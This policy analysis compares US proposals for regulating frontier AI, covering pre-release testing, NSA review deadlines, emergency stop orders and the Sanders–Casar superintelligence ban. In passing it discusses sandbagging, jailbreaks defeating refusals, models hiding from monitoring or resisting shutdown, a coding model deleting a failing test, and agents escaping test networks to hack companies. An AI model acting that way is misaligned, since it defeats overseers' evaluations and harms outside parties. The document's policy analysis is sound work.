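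The office would have dealt with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The under secretary could not have required developers to test for anything else.

### From the test to a decision

Developers would not have had to take the test until the office wrote regulations, which were due a year after enactment. Setting up the office could have taken half of that year.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
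|---|---|---|
| Issue the test, red-teaming standards and regulations | Under secretary | One year after enactment |
| Follow red-teaming and cybersecurity standards, and report on them | Developer | None in the bill |
| Run the test, notify the office and submit the results | Developer | Before deployment |
| Review the model, if the office chooses to | Office | 90 days after accepting the notice |
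| Tell the developer the result | Office | 5 days after the review ends |
| Review a prohibited model again, if the developer asks | Office | 90 days after the request |
| Decide an appeal | Commerce secretary | 90 days |

The two sets of standards would have applied well before the test. The red-teaming standards covered development and training, including the choice of training data, so they could have required a developer to look for dangerous material before training on it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, would have written or chosen the cybersecurity standards, which were meant to prevent the theft of model weights.

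Letting developers run the tests themselves avoids some of the problems of testing in a government laboratory, because the weights could stay at the company and the office would not need enough chips to run every frontier model. But a developer would want a good score, and it could train the model on the test questions or stop red-teaming once the results looked acceptable. Lying to the office would be a federal crime, but mediocre red-teaming might not be a violation.

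The office could have demanded any additional materials it considered necessary for a review. These might have included the model weights, although that clause did not mention them. The bill did not expressly provide for officials to run the test themselves.

### When the office could refuse

The bill would not have required the office to review every model. For each model it reviewed, the office would have applied a standardized rubric to the developer's results and decided whether the developer had done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous outputs. A model with extensive knowledge of pathogens could therefore have passed if its safeguards were good.

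The under secretary could have prohibited a model's deployment if a review found that it posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security in one of the five areas and the office notified the developer within five days of finishing the review. The bill used the word "may", so prohibition would have been optional even when both conditions were met.

The ban would have applied only to a model that the office had already refused. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reports that developers would have had to give the office a 90-day window, but the bill did not require them to wait that long before release. A developer could have submitted its results and released the model the same day. The commerce secretary could have closed this gap through regulations on timing, which the bill allowed. Without them, the office might have prohibited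 a model whose weights many people had already downloaded.

The sponsors promised "a presumption of approval" in their announcement. That phrase does not appear in the bill, but the bill would have had much the same effect, because a developer that had submitted its results could go ahead unless the office acted. The bill did not specify who had the burden of proof in close cases. For the most advanced systems, the Future of Life Institute instead wanted developers to have to prove that a system was suitable for release.

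The senators' April 2024 framework, set out in a letter published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), was also stricter than the bill. It would have required developers to get a license before releasing a model. Licenses would have come in tiers, so that a low-risk model could be released to everyone and a riskier one only to vetted customers. The bill replaced the license with a power to refuse release and did not mention conditional approval.

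The sponsors compared the review to CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. CFIUS often lets a deal proceed on conditions, such as denying foreign owners access to sensitive data. The office could have offered technical feedback after refusing a model, and the developer could then have proposed its own restrictions.

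### Challenges and penalties

A developer that disagreed with a refusal could have submitted new material and asked for another review, which the office would have had to prioritize. The developer could also have appealed to the commerce secretary, who could have confirmed or changed the decision. The bill did not provide for appeals to a court. As under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers could probably still have sued, though judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

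The prison term of up to ten years would have applied only to someone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model. Other violations, including skipping the test, would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could have asked a federal court to enforce the law.

This difference could have rewarded companies for skipping the test. Releasing a model after a refusal would have been a crime, but a company that expected to fail and never took the test would have risked an injunction and fines of up to $365 million a year, with no prison sentence under the bill.

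### A model with worrying biological capability

Suppose the test is in force and a company wants to release a model on September 15. The biology part gives college biology graduates planning problems that someone trying to make a pathogen would face. With only the internet, they solve 25 percent, which is the baseline. In this example, any increase of more than 10 points is a failure under the rubric.

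In the company's test, people solve 27 percent of the problems using the model with its normal refusals, 58 percent when a red team supplies jailbreaks, and 65 percent with the refusals removed. The refusals hinder people who ask directly but do little against those who use jailbreaks.

The company submits its results on June 1. The office accepts the notice on June 8, which gives it until September 5 to finish a review. It asks for the red team's transcripts and learns that one jailbreak, found in an afternoon, works on most of the problems. On July 20 the office concludes that the company has not sufficiently mitigated the risk. On July 23 it prohibits deployment and explains why.

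The company could appeal to the secretary, arguing that most of the information is in published papers. That argument is weak, because people in the baseline group could read the same papers. The company instead adds a separate program that screens questions and answers, and it limits detailed virology to customers whose identity it has checked. The red team now gets people to only 31 percent, which is within the rubric's margin.

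The company asks for a second review on September 10, which the office must finish by December 8. The office clears the model on October 15, a month after the planned release. The bill did not explain how a prohibition ends, but a second review would be pointless if a favorable result did not lift it.

If the company wanted to publish the weights, the office would have good reason to refuse, even though it had cleared the same model as an online service. Anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the screening program and train away its refusals, so the 65 percent result would be the most relevant.

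If the company's testers had given up after an hour, they might have reported 30 percent, and the office might never have opened a review.

### Data centers, cloud providers and chip sellers

S. 5616 would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power. Owners of the largest data centers would have had to report each one's location and owner. Sellers of advanced AI chips and cloud providers would have had to follow "know-your-customer" standards for foreign buyers. They would have collected each customer's name, its ultimate owners and the place where it would use the product, and reported customers who might pose a security risk.

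According to the April 2024 letter, training a frontier model requires "tremendous computing resources", so their supplier could notice a large project before a model exists. The supplier rules might also have helped with groups that the test could not reach. For example, a foreign military could rent American computers to train a model for its own use, and it would not have to submit test results because it would never release the model to the American public.

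The bill counted any entity organized under American law as a United States person, so a foreign buyer could have avoided its checks by setting up a company in Delaware.

The bill also dropped the framework's proposed requirement that developers notify the government before starting to train a frontier model. The office would have known where the largest data centers were, but not necessarily what developers were training in them.

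### What the narrow scope gained and lost

The letter acknowledges concerns about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy and jobs, and says the framework would be "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals to address them. Leaving those problems out made agreement easier, because members of Congress disagree about what counts as disinformation or bias, but almost everyone opposes helping terrorists make nerve agents. Two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent sponsored the bill.

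A short list of risks is also easier to administer, because the government already employs specialists in nuclear weapons, pathogens and network security who can write questions with right and wrong answers. The explicit limit would have reassured developers that a later under secretary could not use the test to police a model's political slant.

The evidence for even these risks was mixed in 2024. The letter cites research by the RAND Corporation and others on how AI might help with biological attacks, but acknowledges that a dedicated person could find much of the information online. A follow-up RAND study that January found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with the chatbots of the time and those written without them. But the bill was written for future models, and tests comparing people with and without a model could show when models began to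 make a significant difference.

The bill does not cover loss of control. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators' earlier framework but asked them to add this danger, arguing that a highly capable autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* described the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The bill's definition of red-teaming does mention "undesirable system behaviors", but only in connection with the five listed risks.

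The cyber tests would have covered part of the loss-of-control problem, because they could show whether a model was able to break into computers. They would not necessarily have shown whether it would do so without being asked. Loss of control could also undermine the other tests, because a model that deliberately did badly on biology questions, a behavior called sandbagging, would look safer than it was. The office could perhaps have required a check for sandbagging when measuring biological capability, but it could not have tested for deception as a separate risk.

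The bill required the office to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" from advanced AI and send Congress a first report within three years. That study could have covered loss of control, but Congress would have had to pass another law before the office could test for it.

Incidents in 2026 make the omission look more serious. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was running them in a security evaluation. S. 5616 defined deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so the pre-deployment review would not have applied to that use. In its September letter, the coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that companies had not been fully open about such incidents involving unreleased models.

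Adding loss of control to the test would have been difficult, and the term is easy to define too broadly. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition, for example, could cover a hotel's coupon error. The FRONTIER Act's definition is narrower. It includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if they could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Romney's bill could have used a similar definition and kept its focus on extreme risks.

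### Introduced in the last two weeks

AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action on the bill after its introduction. With about two weeks left in that Congress, the Senate Commerce Committee had no realistic chance of holding a hearing and a markup. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) acknowledged that the bill came too late to pass but called it a "vital blueprint" for 2025. Romney, who had not run for reelection, also presented it as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming Trump administration.

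Romney left the Senate on January 3, 2025. His four cosponsors stayed, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill. Reed's AI bill with Sen. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, deals with the Pentagon's use of AI weapons, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Cantwell and Young did reintroduce their bill for a voluntary institute in February 2026. Its history suggests that a new version of Romney's bill, S. 5616, would have struggled. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that supporters failed to attach the institute bill to the 2024 defense bill, partly because Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee, which would probably also have received the new version of Romney's bill.

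In September 2026, Senate negotiators again considered giving the commerce secretary power over frontier developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care", under which the secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

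## National Security Agency review with a deadline in the American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act would make developers wait to release a model while the NSA tests it, for 30 days or at most 60. If the NSA recommended changes in time, the developer would generally have to make them before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Romney's bill would have given a Commerce office 90 days to review a model, but would not have made the developer wait for the result.

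Gottheimer and Lawler announced the bill on September 18, 2026, and formally introduced it on November 10, according to MeriTalk. Some September coverage, including New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, treats the announcement as the introduction. CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* (2026) calls the sponsors' proposal the Stop Rogue AI Act, apparently another name for the same bill.

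### From access to recommendations

The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and documents about it before first releasing the model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

New Jersey 101.5 reports that the NSA would have "full access". If that includes a version of the model without refusals, testers can start measuring what the model knows on the first day. With only the public version, they must first find jailbreaks, and a week spent on that is a quarter of the basic review period.

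The NSA would look for AI abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 lists nuclear weapons, although Romney's bill included them.

In a hypothetical cyber test, the NSA builds a copy of a hospital network containing 20 software flaws known to the agency but not to the public. The agency asks the model to find the flaws and write code that exploits them.

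Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, so the recommendations would work more like conditions than advice. A recommendation that no one knows how to carry out would effectively prohibit a model, even if the NSA had no express power to prohibit it. For example, if the NSA told a developer to remove all knowledge useful for making pathogens while leaving the model's medical abilities intact, the developer might never be able to comply.

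### The calendar from day 0 to day 60

The dates in the table depend on three assumptions: the clock starts when the NSA has both the model and the documents, the NSA itself decides whether to extend the review, and a review can end early. News accounts of the bill leave all three unresolved.

| Day | No concerns | Recommendations accepted | Agency silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer hands over access and documents | Developer hands over access and documents | Developer hands over access and documents |
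| 24 | NSA reports that it has no recommendations | Testing continues | Testing continues |
| 25 | Developer releases the model | Testing continues | Testing continues |
| 30 | | NSA extends the review | NSA extends the review |
| 44 | | NSA recommends two changes | Testing continues |
| 56 | | Developer completes the changes and NSA confirms them | Testing continues |
| 57 | | Developer releases the model | Testing continues |
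| 60 | | | Deadline passes without a result |
| 61 | | | Developer may release the model |

In the second case, suppose the jailbroken model writes working attacks for 9 of the 20 flaws. The NSA recommends a program that screens requests, plus identity checks for customers who want the model's security features. The developer adds both, and in a second test the model's attacks work on only one flaw. In the third case, the developer could have released its model on day 31 if the NSA had not extended the review within the first 30 days.

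The 60-day deadline limits how long the NSA can take to reach a result, but it may not limit the total delay. If the developer needs until day 80 to build the screening program, it has to wait, because the government met its deadline. It could wait even longer if the NSA then took three weeks to check the work. Romney's bill set a 90-day limit for reviewing a model a second time. The Commerce Department would need to set a similar limit here, or the check on repairs could become a second review with no deadline.

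Suppose the developer in the first case trains its model further on computer security data and wants to release the new version on day 120. If that counts as a substantial modification, the developer must give the NSA access again, and day 120 becomes the new day 0. With one extension, the new version might not reach customers until day 181. The developer could presumably keep selling the earlier version in the meantime.

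The regulations would have to define "substantial modification" carefully. Developers often adjust a model several times between releases, and training it to break into computers should restart a review, while correcting its tone should not. Changes that the NSA itself recommended are harder to classify, because retraining a model to refuse more requests could alter its behavior a great deal. If those changes restarted the review period, a developer that followed the recommendations would face a longer delay than one whose review the agency never finished.

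Developers could shorten the wait by submitting a nearly finished model while they completed its training. But the agency might then test a version different from the one released to the public, and the final training might count as a substantial modification.

### Release when the deadline passes

A review deadline lets a company plan. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no deadline for the energy secretary to finish a test, and repeated requests for information could delay a release. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer that submitted everything on March 1 would wait no later than April 30 if the agency did not respond. The deadline would also prevent officials who disliked a company from quietly holding its application for a year.

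Federal merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger generally have to notify the government and wait 30 days, and can then complete the deal if the government takes no further step. Officials who need more time can demand more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. The government can also sue after the waiting period ends and ask a court to break up the merged company, which is difficult but possible.

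If the NSA reports a problem after release, the developer of an online service can withdraw the model or add safeguards, but a developer that has published a model's weights may be unable to recall them. Congress could allow release by default after the deadline only for online services and require a completed review before a developer publishes weights. That would protect most companies from delay and prevent a missed deadline from allowing the release that is hardest to reverse, although it would put developers of open models at a disadvantage.

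Release by default also makes the safeguard depend on how many testers the NSA has. Suppose five developers each submit four new or substantially modified models a year, 20 in total. Two teams that each spend the full 60 days on one model at a time could finish about 12 reviews. Developers could legally release the other eight models to the public without a completed review. Four teams could handle all 20 if companies spread their releases evenly over the year.

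In a shortage, the NSA would probably finish the quick cases and let the deadline pass on models that needed more work, which are likely to include the most capable ones. To avoid that, it might recommend on day 59 that a developer delay release until testing is complete. If the regulations treated this as a valid recommendation, the deadline would do little to limit how long a review could take.

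The government could still try other laws after a deadline passed. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export license before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order followed a report that the models' safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Export controls would be less effective against a company that could quickly separate its users or had already published its models' weights.

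### Whether 30 to 60 days is enough

Outside testers have worked on shorter schedules. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, got access to early versions of OpenAI's o3 about three weeks before the model's release in April 2025 and described its results as preliminary. When the American and British AI safety institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, they cautioned that their time was limited and that more of it could have broadened their findings. Thirty days would give testers modestly more time than METR had, and 60 days would give them nearly three times as much.

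Testers have also found dangerous capabilities in longer evaluations that a 60-day review could miss. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, spending much of the time between on testing and safety work. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times in 2025 that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. That is one person's recollection of an older model, but the bill's 60-day deadline would have fallen at about that point.

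How much testing the NSA could do in 60 days would depend on the kind of test. Software can put thousands of questions to a model and score the answers within days. A skilled red team may need several weeks, because it has to learn how a model responds before it can find the best jailbreaks. A study like the forty-person biology exercise takes longer still. Officials could recruit the volunteers and write the questions before a model arrived, and they could reuse the control group's results for a while. If testers had to watch people carry out laboratory work, 60 days would often be too short.

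Sixty days is probably enough to check a model against existing tests and find its more obvious weaknesses. It is probably too short to evaluate an unfamiliar ability, since testers would first have to design a way to measure it. The bill allows only one extension, according to New Jersey 101.5, so if testing were still unfinished after that, the agency would have to make its recommendations on incomplete evidence or let the model through.

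Some of this work could start before day 0 if developers agreed to share early versions of a model, as they can for up to 30 days under the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409. The NSA could then follow the model during training and prepare its tests. The mandate might make developers more willing to share early versions, because early cooperation would make a last-minute extension less likely.

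### Clearances, capacity and secrecy

Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, argues for government review on the grounds that private testers lack clearances and capacity. The argument about clearances is strongest for cyberattacks and weapons, where the best test questions are often secret. For example, a private tester without access to classified information could not build the hospital test.

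The government could give private testers security clearances, as it already does for employees of private contractors. That would take months and require a law or an agency to sponsor the testers.

The argument about capacity also applies to the NSA. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which Gottheimer and three colleagues proposed in June 2025 (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025), would give the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a different task, developing strategies to protect AI technology from theft. Both that task and the cyber part of a model review would draw on the NSA's existing skills in network defense. For pathogens and nerve agents, the NSA would need outside specialists, and arranging their help could use up part of the 30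 days.

Gottheimer also argues against relying on voluntary cooperation. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he credits "good actors" with working quickly with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but adds that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm." His argument supports a legal duty to submit models for review, though not necessarily by the NSA.

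A secret review would be hard for anyone outside the government to check. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter article mainly about private auditors, argues that an assessor who won't explain a refusal "leaves no record that a court, a rival evaluator, or the public can test." The problem could be worse with an intelligence agency, because the reasons for a recommendation might be classified. A developer's engineers might have to fix a weakness they lacked the clearance to read about, and a court might have little evidence for judging whether the recommendation was reasonable. The Constitution may also require procedural safeguards, such as prompt review by a judge, if a recommendation stops a company from publishing.

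Developers and their customers have further reason for caution because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a weakness it found in a model might be useful to it. The agency knew about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before Microsoft fixed it, and had a tool, EternalBlue, that exploited the flaw. Hackers published the tool in 2017, and other attackers soon used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

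Foreign customers might also suspect that a secret recommendation had changed a model to help American intelligence. In 2013, NIST advised people to stop using a random-number generator in a federal encryption standard after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had weakened it. A company selling its model to a European government could not easily disprove a similar suspicion if it was forbidden to describe what the NSA had asked for.

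Congress could reduce these risks without making the tests public. It could bar the NSA from using a submitted model for intelligence operations, require it to tell the developer about every weakness it finds, and have an inspector general check that it does both. The NSA could also publish how many reviews it completed and how many it did not finish by the deadline. Without the second figure, the public could not tell whether the NSA had cleared a newly released model or had never finished testing it.

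## Orders to stop a model, pauses on development and company charters

The NSA review in Gottheimer's bill would happen before release, but a model can also do damage during testing or long after release. Several proposals would let the government stop a model once danger appears. Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go further and halt advanced AI development until a new federal department can review it.

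### The Commerce Department's emergency order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July House text defines this as a present or impending risk that meets the bill's usual threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The secretary could stop development and internal use as well as deployment, so an order could apply to an unreleased model.

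An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or let the model run if the developer added specified safeguards. If criminals were using a model's programming interface to write malware, the secretary could close that interface without cutting off the developer's hospital customers.

The process would normally start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The secretary would have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow that. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The department would have to share the information it relied on and show "adequate evidence", but the secretary could choose the hearing officer.

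To continue the stop, the secretary would have to issue a final order that gives the facts and reasons in writing. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to lift an order once the danger had passed.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Until a final order was issued, no court could review a provisional order except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day might wait 37 days before it could challenge the evidence in court. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer might never get that chance.

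The bill's heaviest penalties are for violating an order, which would cost up to $10 million a day and could bring ten years in prison if the violation was willful.

The section would also be the "exclusive means" by which any official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could therefore no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done in June when its order led Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable worldwide. Officials could still use other laws against lesser risks, so the government might have more tools for moderate risks than for the worst ones. They might also describe a grave risk as moderate to avoid the hearing rules, though a court could disregard that description.

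### A judge decides first in Anthropic's draft

Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026, the Commerce Department could obtain a stop order only by persuading a federal judge that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape posed an imminent danger.

Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from an official who acted on weak evidence or out of hostility to a particular developer. It could also make an order harder to challenge afterward. Under ordinary federal rules, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, and in urgent cases without hearing from the other side. But the department would have to assemble its evidence first, and the company's own engineers might be the only people in the courtroom who understood the model.

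Hashim's objection that Anthropic's draft could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release is strongest when the government has a strong suspicion but little proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop the model and gather evidence during the 45 days. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could keep running while officials looked for enough evidence to convince a judge.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

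The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 House bill, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The department would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

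Within 90 days of enactment, the department would issue rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop a system from running, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. The department would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. A sudden shutdown could cause harm if, for example, a power company depended on the model.

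The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power to shut down models the government considers too dangerous, but under the bill the secretary could not give an order about a dangerous model that had not yet caused a covered incident.

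Like the Hawley–Blumenthal definition of loss of control, this one could cover trivial errors, such as a coding model deleting a failing test to make its work look finished. The company's main protection is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The developer would get no hearing before the order took effect. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a shutdown could outlast the emergency unless the secretary or the court ended it.

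| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at the government's request | Homeland Security secretary |
| Required finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of one of three kinds | An incident has already occurred |
| Chance to respond | Usually before the order; hearing on request | In court | Reconsideration after the order |
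| Court review | After a final order | Built into the decision | Petition within 60 days |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | No limit reported | None |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $10 million a day | No figure reported | $20 million a day |

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a fourth version that would combine the proposed duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. Making a company prove it was taking reasonable steps would help officials who had good reason to worry but could not see the company's records. It was unclear from the news reports what hearing a company would get before a block or how long the block would last.

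### The Sanders–Casar ban and pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop work before anyone had identified a particular danger. Sanders and Casar announced it on September 3 and introduced it on September 23 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives September 3 as the date of introduction.

The bill combines a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI development. The ban depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined, and the sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Some models already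 on sale might have met that description. The sponsors' later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the government. No one has a test for this capability. Evaluators can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but they would have to infer from many such results whether it could overthrow a government. A developer would also have to predict before training whether a system would have this capability, because developing such a system would be a crime.

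The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was operating and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout development and use, and would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

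The sponsors' summaries give no deadline for the rules. A new agency can take years to write rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and it issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, even though it had inherited staff and powers from other agencies. A similar schedule would stop advanced development for two and a half years.

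The pause could also end too easily. The president would choose the department's leader. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill's introduction that his government would encourage superintelligence. A secretary who agreed with him could write lenient rules and lift the pause within months. The ban on superintelligence would remain, but the same secretary would enforce it.

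In March 2026, Sanders proposed a different moratorium with stricter terms, under which no agency could lift it. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that his bill with Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes a law expressly ending the moratorium.

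Casar says the superintelligence bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons or to build new AI in place of humans. The second prohibition could affect ordinary work at AI companies, whose engineers already use models to write much of their code, so the rules would have to distinguish a model that helps an engineer from one that replaces the research team.

People who violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that could force them to dissolve. Dissolution would also punish shareholders and employees who knew nothing of the violation, and someone would have to take custody of the company's model weights. Unless the department took control of the system first, a buyer in bankruptcy could acquire what Congress wanted destroyed.

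### Jayapal's charter framework

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a framework that would require federal charters for AI companies and set up government testing facilities. A charter is legal permission for a company to exist or to do a certain kind of business. Most American companies get their charters from a state, and Delaware does not examine a company's products before granting one.

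National banks show how a federal charter can work as a regulatory tool. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury Department, grants the charters and sends examiners into the banks. If a bank becomes unsafe, the office can order changes or, in the worst cases, close the bank. The examiners don't have to wait for a disaster or prove that a particular loan will fail.

A charter would let the government respond to a pattern of careless behavior. For example, an official could restrict a developer that had suffered three security failures in a year, even if no single model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government laboratories could supply independent evidence. But taking away a charter would disrupt customers of the company's safe products, so officials might hesitate to do so. A bill based on the framework would need lesser penalties, such as a ban on new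 training runs, and a definition of which companies need a charter.

### An escape during a test

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on an isolated network. On Monday the model finds a misconfigured server, reaches the internet and breaks into a payroll company, where it copies customer records. The damage comes to $30 million and no one is hurt. The developer discovers the attack on Friday and ends the test. Incidents like this happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026.

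Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 72 hours from Friday to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department. The secretary could then restrict the model even though it was unreleased, but would have to find a risk of damage much greater than $30 million. The developer would argue that it has fixed the server and that no danger remains. The secretary's best answer might be a narrow order barring further hacking tests until outside engineers confirm that the network is isolated.

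The case would fit the list of dangers in Anthropic's draft, which includes both cyberattacks and escapes. Urgency would again be hard to show, because the company would already have switched off the model by the time a judge considered the case.

The Kill Switch Act might not apply to the model's attack on a payroll company, because the attack began in a structured test and the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the model left when it attacked the company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still apply.

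A second obstacle is that the bill covers only companies that make a system available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so the company could argue that the model was exempt until the department changed these definitions by rule. The department would have to review the definitions every year.

Even so, the sponsors cited OpenAI's test incident to show the need for the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Lieu made a similar argument in an August interview, excerpted in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The exclusion sensibly lets companies provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without risking a shutdown order. Limiting it to conduct that stays inside the test environment would keep that protection and bring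 the payroll attack under the bill.

If the Senate draft only let the government block a release, it would not stop the company from resuming its tests, although the secretary could use the duty of care to demand proof that the network was now secure. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company that obeyed the pause would not have developed a new model of this kind. If the model already existed, the new department would supervise the removal of its hacking abilities, but the department might not yet be open during the pause.

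### Speed, evidence and mistakes

The government can act only after it learns of a problem. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would give them three. In the payroll example, the report might arrive 19 days after the attack, and the secretary's ability to issue an order within minutes would not make up for that delay.

Acting quickly also means acting on less evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the secretary had already published methods for making one. This gives the department a reason to delay publishing the methods, because until it does, the secretary could issue a final order with no assessment. Congress could remove that incentive by setting a deadline for publication.

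Mistaken orders could be expensive. If a model brings in $40 million a day, stopping it for 45 days costs its developer $1.8 billion. If officials see a 1 percent chance that the model will cause $100 billion in damage during that time, the expected loss is $1 billion, so on this arithmetic a full shutdown costs more than it saves. Disabling one feature that earns $2 million a day would cost $90 million, which is easy to justify if it removes nearly all the danger. The FRONTIER Act allows such narrow orders but does not compensate developers for mistaken ones.

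### Stopping a model without testing it first

The power to stop a model can work without mandatory testing when the danger is visible. A hacked company will probably notice and call the police, and officials can trace the attack to a model. But if a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen, its users may be the only people who know, and the first sign could be an outbreak.

The Kill Switch Act has no testing requirement, so it would be weakest against that kind of danger. The FRONTIER Act would at least give the secretary incident reports and referrals from IVOs, though a referral might not be based on an independent test of the model.

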